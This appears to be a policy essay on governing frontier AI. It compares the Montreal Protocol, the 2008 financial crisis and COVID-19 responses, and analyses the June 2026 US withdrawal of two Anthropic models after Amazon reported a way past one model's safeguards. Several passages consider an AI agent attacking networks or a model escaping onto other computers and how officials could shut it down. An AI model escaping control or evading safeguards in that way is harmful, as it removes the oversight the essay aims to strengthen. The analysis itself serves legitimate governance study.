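In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes starting with steps a single company can take, such as giving METR the closer access it now has at Anthropic. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, so slowing down within the democracies alone might achieve a lot.

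Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

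The two sides agree more than this suggests, since both support domestic limits and talks with China. They disagree mainly about how much safety research remains to be done, which nobody can measure. If Lifland is right, a slowdown limited to the democracies would not give researchers enough time to solve the problem. That uncertainty is a good reason to begin international talks at the same time as domestic regulation.

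### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how an agreement can start with some countries and draw in the rest. Its members agreed to cut their use of CFCs, refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone layer is a public good, so each country had a reason to let the others bear the cost.

The treaty changed this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from nonmembers, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3 units, and staying out costs it 0.1 units in lost trade for each member. The country stays out when there are 10 members, because it loses only 1 unit, but joins when there are 50, because it would otherwise lose 5, and its joining raises the cost for countries still outside.

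The difficulty is getting the first members to join. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it was ratified by at least 11 countries that together used at least two-thirds of the world's CFCs, so the first to ratify did not have to worry about bearing the cost alone. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

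In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. It also helped that the United States stood to gain much more from protecting the ozone layer than it would spend, and that chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs.

Members of an AI safety treaty could set similar trade limits by refusing to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to countries outside it, and refusing to buy AI services from developers there. They could also offer members cheap access to tested models, much as the Montreal fund paid poorer countries to comply. A small country that wanted AI for its hospitals and businesses would then have good reason to join.

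The Montreal Protocol is a poor match for AI in other ways too. Protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort, so if countries producing 5 percent of CFCs had stayed out, the treaty would still have achieved most of its aim. An AI treaty that left out one capable developer could fail completely. Trade in AI is also harder to police. Inspectors can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell from a drug whether a company used a forbidden model to design it. Even the Montreal members decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them.

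AI also has no substitute as convenient as the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Narrow or less capable models could do much of the same work, but a government that expects a military advantage from the most powerful models might accept heavy trade losses to get them. The United States and China are the most likely to make that choice and the hardest for others to pressure. Trade limits could bring smaller countries into an AI treaty, but probably only after those two had agreed to it.

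## Divided authority in the 2008 crisis and COVID-19

AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to show whether one authority or several would better handle an emergency if agreements and safety rules fail. The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic are useful comparisons because both crossed borders quickly, involved dozens of authorities and led to long official inquiries.

An emergency involves at least five tasks, and the best arrangement may differ between them. The table gives a first guess for each.

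| Task | What it involves | Who might do it better | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing the danger and warning others | Several | One may see what the others miss |
| Deciding | Choosing a response | One | Negotiation takes time |
| Acting | Carrying out the response | One | Separate actions can conflict |
| Supplying | Finding money and equipment | One | Rival buyers push up prices |
| Correcting errors | Finding and fixing mistakes in the response | Several | People are slow to see their own mistakes |

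Two crises can expose weak points in this hypothesis but can't prove it, because nobody can rerun them under a different arrangement.

### Noticing

American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurer, bet on US mortgages in two ways. Its Financial Products division sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a loan or bond defaults. AIG's life insurers also lent out their bonds for cash, much of which AIG invested in mortgage securities. If those securities lost value, customers of both businesses could demand money at the same time.

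The two businesses had different supervisors. State regulators oversaw the insurers, but federal law barred them from regulating the swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal regulator of savings banks, was responsible for the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets (OTS testimony, 2010), about a tenth of a percent of AIG's total. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not supervise AIG.

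According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the bailouts for Congress, the state regulators noticed in mid-2007 that AIG's bond-lending program had put 60 percent of its $76 billion into mortgage securities. They got AIG to start winding the program down. They later said that the program alone would not have bankrupted the insurers, because the parent company could have covered the losses. But the parent needed the same money to pay its swap customers, so a supervisor could assess one part of AIG correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole.

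Common ownership did not solve this problem. AIG's insurance subsidiaries were buying more mortgage securities just as its Financial Products unit stopped insuring new ones because it considered them too risky.

At a Senate hearing on AIG in March 2009, a Federal Reserve official blamed the lack of a single overseer. Scott Polakoff, acting head of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), interrupted to say that his agency should accept some responsibility, according to LAist. On paper, AIG did have a single overseer. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Bailout of AIG* reports that European law required a supervisor for the whole group and that the OTS had sought that role.

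In practice, the OTS could not supervise AIG adequately. In July 2007 it judged the risk from the swaps too small to measure. In March 2008 it wrote to AIG that oversight of Financial Products was inadequate, according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). But it began an in-depth review of the swaps only that September, ten days before AIG asked for a rescue. The official in charge of the OTS team told ProPublica that they had "missed the impact" of clauses requiring AIG to hand over cash if the market or its credit rating fell (*Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*).

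AIG had so many supervisors that none could add up its risks, and too few of them were allowed to examine its credit default swaps. A second opinion did help, but it came late. In August 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision told the New York Fed that it was comfortable with AIG's access to cash. The Fed's analysts correctly disagreed, about a month before AIG collapsed.

Other risks had no supervisor. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary during the crisis, said that one large market for short-term loans had grown "with no single regulator having a purview of it," as quoted in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Systemic Risk Concerns*.

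Congress tried to fix this in July 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regilators have votes. The council looks for risks that no single agency covers, using data gathered by a new research office. With a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can put a large company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did this to AIG in 2013, so the insurer answered to the Fed as well as the states, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Five years later AIG bailout still resonates* (2013).

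The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a compromise between having one regulator and having many. Critics had blamed fragmented regulation for the crisis, but Doran observes that Congress added new agencies to the existing ones. The council can recommend that a regulator tighten its rules but can't order it to. Its strongest power is to place companies under the Fed's supervision. It did this to four companies, but one won its release in court and the council released the other three, so none remained by the end of 2018.

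### Deciding

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $600 billion in assets, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. Officials had worried about Lehman since the near-failure of a smaller rival, Bear Stearns, six months earlier, but in August they still lacked the information to plan for a bankruptcy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Bankruptcy of Lehman* reports that New York Fed officials were reluctant to ask for some of Lehman's contracts because the request itself might alarm the market.

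On Friday, September 12, the Treasury and the Fed called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting. By Sunday the banks had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hardest-to-sell assets, so that another company could buy the rest. Barclays, a British bank, was the only buyer left. Someone also had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed, or its trading partners would pull out.

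In *Statement by Thomas C. Baxter, Jr* (2010), the New York Fed's chief lawyer blamed a British rule for the failure of Barclays' deal to buy Lehman Brothers. He said Barclays could not give the guarantee the deal needed without a shareholder vote, which would take days at least, and the British authorities would not waive the requirement. British officials gave a different reason. The head of Britain's financial regulator agreed with Barclays that any deal needed American funding, according to the Taipei Times (2009). Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that the regulator's chairman told the New York Fed there was no British solution without a US guarantee.

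Paulson had told the banks that the government would not contribute a penny. Baxter said that the Fed had no legal authority to give an unlimited guarantee without collateral, although some economists doubt that the law was the real obstacle. Each government was waiting for the other to take the risk, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and no higher authority could decide which of them should take it.

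The bankruptcy set off what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls the worst market disruption in postwar American history. The British refusal may still have been sensible for Britain, even though the outcome looks like a clear failure of divided authority. British taxpayers might have had to rescue Barclays if Lehman's losses had bankrupted it. Two days after the bankruptcy, Barclays bought much of Lehman's American business without taking on the whole company. A single authority would have decided faster, but it might have approved a merger that caused a second bank to fail.

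The pandemic tested divided authority differently, because governments could impose lockdowns without one another's consent. Britain's four governments all told people to stay at home from March 23, 2020. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the response "too little, too late." The inquiry cited modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. That figure is uncertain, and the inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* notes that the head of the UK's statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry about how it had presented the modeling.

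Having four governments did not help much, because they relied on largely the same scientific advice. In the United States, by contrast, six counties around San Francisco issued stay-at-home orders on March 16, three days before California issued one statewide. Other American governments acted late or not at all, but the counties could protect their own residents without waiting for them.

A single authority therefore seems to decide better when a response needs everyone's consent, as the Lehman rescue did. When each authority can usefully act alone, having several lets the quickest one start early.

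### Acting

The Federal Reserve acted much faster when it didn't need anyone else's consent. On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it could run out of cash within days. A plan for private banks to lend the money collapsed after Lehman's bankruptcy on Monday. On Tuesday the Fed offered AIG up to $85 billion. Government help eventually reached $182 billion, and the Treasury said the government recovered $205 billion.

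The profit doesn't show that the Fed handled AIG well. The Congressional Oversight Panel argued that officials could have tried earlier and harder to arrange a private rescue, though it accepted that this might have proved impossible. Instead, they concentrated on Lehman and left AIG to find its own money. When a bank's chief executive asked about AIG at the Friday meeting, Timothy Geithner, head of the New York Fed, replied, "Let's focus on Lehman." AIG had to wait because the same few people were dealing with both companies, and more centers of authority might have helped.

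A single authority can also fail to act. Before the crisis, the Federal Reserve could have set prudent nationwide standards for mortgage lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls it "the one entity empowered to do so" and considers its inaction the prime example of officials ignoring warnings. Some states had tried to act. North Carolina passed a law against abusive mortgages in 1999, but in 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from many such state laws, removing a backup that the country later needed.

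The commission also criticized the government for adding to the panic by rescuing Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then rescuing AIG. Mostly the same officials made all three decisions, so putting a few people in charge did not make the response consistent.

### Supplying

Foreign banks had borrowed huge sums in dollars before the crisis, and by September 2008 they were struggling to renew those loans. The European Central Bank could create euros to help them, but not dollars. The Federal Reserve solved this with currency swap lines, which worked in four steps:

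1. The Fed gave the European Central Bank dollars and received euros of equal value.
2. The European Central Bank lent the dollars to banks in its own area, in return for collateral.
3. The banks repaid the European Central Bank after a set period, from one day to about three months.
4. The two central banks swapped their currencies back at the original exchange rate, and the Fed received interest.

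The Federal Reserve opened two small dollar swap lines with foreign central banks in December 2007. On October 13, 2008, it removed the limits on its lines with the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank. It eventually had lines with 14 central banks, with more than $580 billion outstanding at the peak. If a European bank failed to repay dollars it had borrowed from the European Central Bank, the European Central Bank bore the loss. The Fed lost nothing on the lines.

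This division of labor was productive because only the Fed could supply the dollars, while each foreign central bank knew its own banks better than the Fed did. The drawback was that the Fed decided which countries got a line, and some that asked did not get one. Six central banks, including the Fed, made their lines permanent in 2013, so the Fed could move within days when the pandemic caused another dollar shortage. It cut the price of the lines on March 15, 2020, and added lines for nine more central banks on March 19.

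Buying medical equipment went much worse. On March 16, 2020, President Trump told American governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment themselves. The states then bid against one another and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. New York's governor said that the price of a ventilator rose from about $25,000 to $45,000. Higher prices can encourage factories to make more ventilators, but over a few weeks they mainly determine who gets the existing ones. The states did adjust. Oregon lent New York 140 ventilators in early April, and in May seven northeastern states agreed to buy supplies together.

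Britain bought protective equipment such as masks and gowns more centrally, but still wasted most of the money. The inquiry's *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), published in July 2026, found that the UK government and those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland spent about £14.9 billion and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Buyers could not easily find out how much equipment hospitals had or how fast they were using it, and the data systems in different parts of the UK did not work together. Some local health staff ordered gowns on Amazon with their own credit cards. Britain also depended too heavily on suppliers in China.

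Hallett credits officials with eventually getting equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded. Still, a single large buyer prevents competition between buyers within a country but can make a much larger mistake than a small buyer can. It also has to compete abroad, since governments around the world wanted the same masks.

Vaccines are the best case for combining one budget with several suppliers. Hallett writes in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, which backed six main candidates based on three technologies. It ordered doses and helped pay for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. American regulators authorized the first on December 11, less than seven months after the program began, and a second a week later. Two of the six never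 received authorization in the United States.

If each candidate had an independent 30 percent chance of success within a year, a government that backed one would probably have failed, while one that backed six would have had about an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88). If each candidate cost $2 billion and the pandemic cost the country $100 billion a month, the five extra candidates would pay for themselves by ending the pandemic three days sooner.

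The six candidates were not fully independent, because they all trained the immune system to recognize the virus's spike protein. If that had been a poor target, they could all have failed together. Britain also ordered a vaccine made from the whole inactivated virus, which gave it some protection against this risk, though it did not end up needing it. Boad (2026), in *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"*, reports that Britain had an effective vaccine within a year of its first case, and that Hallett cited a study crediting the speed of vaccination with saving nearly half a million lives.

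### Correcting errors

The American testing failure shows the danger of depending on a single source. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a COVID-19 test in mid-January 2020. One of its laboratories designed the chemical ingredients and another made them. The CDC sent the kits to state laboratories in early February. Within days, many of these laboratories found that the kits gave wrong results on samples containing no virus. The *Summary of the Findings* (2020) from the US health department's Office of the General Counsel concluded that contamination was the likely, but not certain, cause.

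The state laboratories caught the mistake quickly, as the hypothesis predicts, but they had no other test to use. Hospital and university laboratories could normally use their own tests without federal approval, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This rule was meant to ensure good tests, but it removed the alternatives when the official test failed. The FDA let laboratories use the official test without the faulty component on February 26 and relaxed the authorization rule on February 29.

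During those three weeks, the faulty kits delayed the American response at a critical point, according to Dark Daily (2024), a laboratory trade publication. On February 25, flu researchers in Seattle began testing samples without official approval. They soon found the virus in a teenager who had not traveled recently, which meant it had been spreading locally undetected.

South Korea confirmed its first case on January 20, the same day as the United States. Its government asked several companies to develop tests in late January, authorized the first test on February 4, and could test more than 10,000 people a day by early March. South Korea combined one authority with several suppliers, as Operation Warp Speed later did.

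Better management at the CDC might also have prevented the failure. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) attributes the failure to weak internal controls and notes that the CDC eventually made a working kit. More suppliers can also bring more bad products. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, with very little review. Dozens of unreliable tests reached the market, and the agency had to tighten the rules in May.

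COVID-19 vaccination was another case in which several authorities could each catch a danger. On March 11, 2021, Denmark and Norway suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Britain had already given millions of doses, and on April 7 its advisers recommended offering people under 30 a different vaccine. The pauses in other countries probably helped establish the risk sooner, but they also delayed vaccinations for older people, for whom the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks.

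### What would be different in an AI emergency

An AI emergency may differ most from these two crises in its speed. The Fed had four days to save AIG, and British COVID cases were doubling roughly every three days before the first lockdown. An AI agent that broke into computer networks could attack thousands of them within hours. Even a weekend of deliberation, as with Lehman, would take too long, so governments would have to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and what evidence is enough. The swap lines are an encouraging precedent, because central banks that had already agreed on the terms could respond to the next crisis in days.

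Private companies would also control the most important equipment. The Federal Reserve could create the dollars AIG needed, and governments could close schools themselves. To stop a runaway model, officials would need help from its developer and the cloud companies running it. Developers may be slow to admit a problem, as AIG's managers were in 2008, so the authority to order a shutdown should not depend on the developer reporting the problem first.

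Bank rescues have no direct counterpart in AI safety, because a loan can't stop a model that has escaped. But hospitals and businesses could suffer if the authorities suddenly shut down a model they rely on. After Lehman's parent company went bankrupt, the New York Fed kept lending to its American trading arm so that it could close in a more orderly way. An AI equivalent of that lending would be a reserve of tested, less capable models ready to take over essential work. Without such a reserve, officials might hesitate to switch off a dangerous model, much as they felt unable to let AIG fail.

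A software fix is the closest equivalent to a vaccine, and it is easier to distribute because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, while factories had to produce billions of vaccine doses. But a fix usually closes only one weakness, and a capable AI agent could look for another the same day, whereas viruses change without searching for a way around a defense. Governments could still borrow the method of Operation Warp Speed and pay several teams, each using a different AI model, to build defenses, preferably before an emergency.

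Independent testing would matter as much for AI as it did for COVID-19. If the only official test of a dangerous model were faulty, outside researchers would need permission, computing power and access to the model to discover the fault. An emergency law could grant these in advance to several qualified teams, so they would not have to wait weeks for approval as American laboratories did in February 2020.

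## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market, although it had no settled procedure for doing so. A few officials made the decision in about a day and reversed it 18 days later. The case is the closest thing so far to a test of having a lead actor for AI, though people still disagree about whether the models were dangerous.

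### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave three departments 60 days to arrange how the government would deal with developers of the most capable models. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which would soon take the decisive action, was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

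The departments had to create a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get early access. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before those partners do, so the public may get it more than a month after the government.

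Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore can't cite the order as authority for a licensing system, but another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws, such as export controls. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the later events a "stark contradiction" of the order, though they contradicted its spirit more clearly than its wording.

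Some critics thought the order did too little. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join.

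### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

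On June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably verify users' nationality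 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

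Anthropic could sell the models, but Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report that Lutnick reserved the right to consider a license requirement again if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

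No law obliged OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, made this connection at a House hearing in July, saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. That description seems fair for the leading American developers, since a company that expects an order if it refuses a request has little choice.

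### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A senior official called the controls "a last resort," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fears that Mythos had reached China, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, may have been a second reason. The US and Chinese governments had no AI incident channel until September.

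Anthropic replied that Amazon's finding was minor. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including one from China, and found that they could do the same things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Both claims could be true if Mythos was more capable than any rival but the method Amazon found gave access to none of its special abilities.

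Outside opinion mostly favored Anthropic. The security expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own AI testing center found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that administration officials told the center in June to pause its public reports, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of the findings.

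The government's motives are also in doubt. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the controls. The Cato Institute argues that if the controls were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that officials were targeting only Anthropic, although a request is much milder than an order.

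### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. A 2018 statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce has often notified chip companies this way in private letters, which take effect without public consultation.

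It is unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the model stays on the company's computers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

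Commerce could reply that a foreign company can partly copy a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States doesn't cover that version.

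The regulation behind the second ground concerns military intelligence services in listed countries, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Germans. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible on its face but the facts unclear. That authority is strongest for the model's weights, which someone could copy and take abroad, and weakest for ordinary customers, who never see the weights.

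Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

### Who noticed, who decided and who could object

Amazon gave its warning after official testers in two countries had examined the safeguards. This supports having several bodies look for dangers, whatever one thinks of Amazon's finding. Amazon had mixed interests, because it sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. The warning is easier to believe because it could hurt that investment.

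Only Anthropic and the federal government could take the models away from everyone. Several senior officials took part, including the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, but all answered to the president. Kessler told the House that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but not necessarily letters that impose a license requirement.

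Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion, a legal technology start-up with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law usually used to challenge federal agencies. Challengers must therefore argue mainly that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was poorly reasoned.

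Congress held its hearing after the controls had ended. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

U.S. states had no formal part in the decision. Within the 15 days California allows for reporting a critical incident, the federal government shut the models down and began restoring access for some users. Britain had helped test Fable, but its citizens lost access along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the order also clashed with Trump's own program to supply American AI to allies.

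### What the speed was worth

The government went from a warning to a shutdown in about a day. That speed would have been a large advantage if Amazon had found a serious danger. Deciding quickly is the emergency task that seems to suit a single authority best. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers turned out to be an effective one, since the company could cut off every user within hours.

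Speed matters much less if attackers can do the same things with another model. Anthropic's tests suggest that they could, and an American order can't withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. If so, the shutdown mostly inconvenienced Fable's legitimate users.

The government was also much slower to correct its order than to issue it. Rozenshtein warned on June 15 that restricting foreign employees' access could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them 11 days later. Another department might have caught this flaw in a quick review before the letter went out.

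A shutdown can make sense on the first day but not on the tenth. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do each day if it were, and C the daily cost of switching it off. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If officials put p at 20 percent when they first hear of a problem, the possible harm has to be more than 5 times the cost to justify an order. If tests then lower p to 2 percent, the harm has to be more than 50 times the cost. Officials can therefore be right to act before they have all the facts, provided that someone soon checks whether the order is still needed. In June 2026, the officials who had issued the order made that check themselves.

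The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether the order was needed, since the shutdown may have prevented one or there might have been none anyway. Anthropic also obeyed within hours and controlled every copy it was serving. A shutdown order would face a much harder test if a developer refused or a model had escaped onto other computers.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1 but has not published it. Curi reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, during which the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

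Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, which would do little about accidents in earlier testing. The framework also excludes open models.

Secrecy could make the framework less effective. Companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

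The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the text, the names of participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The first message dates from June 25, so officials were approving customers more than a month before the framework was finished.

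The government argues that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security. It relies partly on an exemption for classified information, although The Next Web reported in August that the framework itself was not classified. Officials may have classified it since, or the framework may reveal the secret threshold for covered models. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's arguments by November 6.

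## Designs between one lead regulator and many

When the US government withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026, a few federal officials made the decision alone. A legislature can combine central and separate authority in several ways that fall between that arrangement and giving every state a veto over every model. For example, one body can write the rules while others enforce them.

### Four designs

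| Design | Who decides | Who can object | Who must act if others do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exclusive regulator | The regulator | The developer, in court; other bodies can only comment | Nobody |
| National floor that states may exceed | The national regulator sets a minimum, and each state can add to it | Any state, by setting a stricter rule for its own territory | Nobody, unless the law gives the national regulator a duty |
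| Lead body that coordinates the rest | Each member in its own field, and the lead body when they disagree | Any member, and the lead body has to answer | The lead body |
| Independent bodies with a backstop | Each body separately | Any body, by using its own powers | The backstop, by a deadline |

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September proposal for a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a department would be the sole regulator of AI safety only if Congress also took that authority away from the states and other federal agencies.

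The minimum wage is a familiar national floor. Federal law sets a minimum of $7.25 an hour, and many states require more.

European privacy law is fairly close to the third design. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads the case, other countries' regulators can object to its draft decision, and a joint board settles what they can't agree on. Ireland's regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. Eight other regulators objected, and the fine rose to €225 million. The case took nearly three years, which would be far too long for deciding on a model release.

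Under the US Clean Air Act, each state writes its own plan for meeting national air quality limits, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as a backstop. If a state fails to produce an adequate plan, the EPA has two years to write one itself. The EPA has often missed such deadlines, and states and campaigners have had to sue it. A law that relies on a backstop regulator therefore needs to give someone the power to make that regulator act.

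### The American dispute over preemption

Preemption happens when a higher government displaces lower governments' laws. Congress can preempt with a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or with a ceiling, which does not.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. But a president can't cancel a state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a long moratorium on state AI regulation. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, though with more targeted bills than before.

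Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House then told Congress that states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep control over their own use of AI, as well as their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

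In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, large developers would have faced federal duties similar to those in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still have enforced these duties, so the draft would have centralized the rules more than their enforcement.

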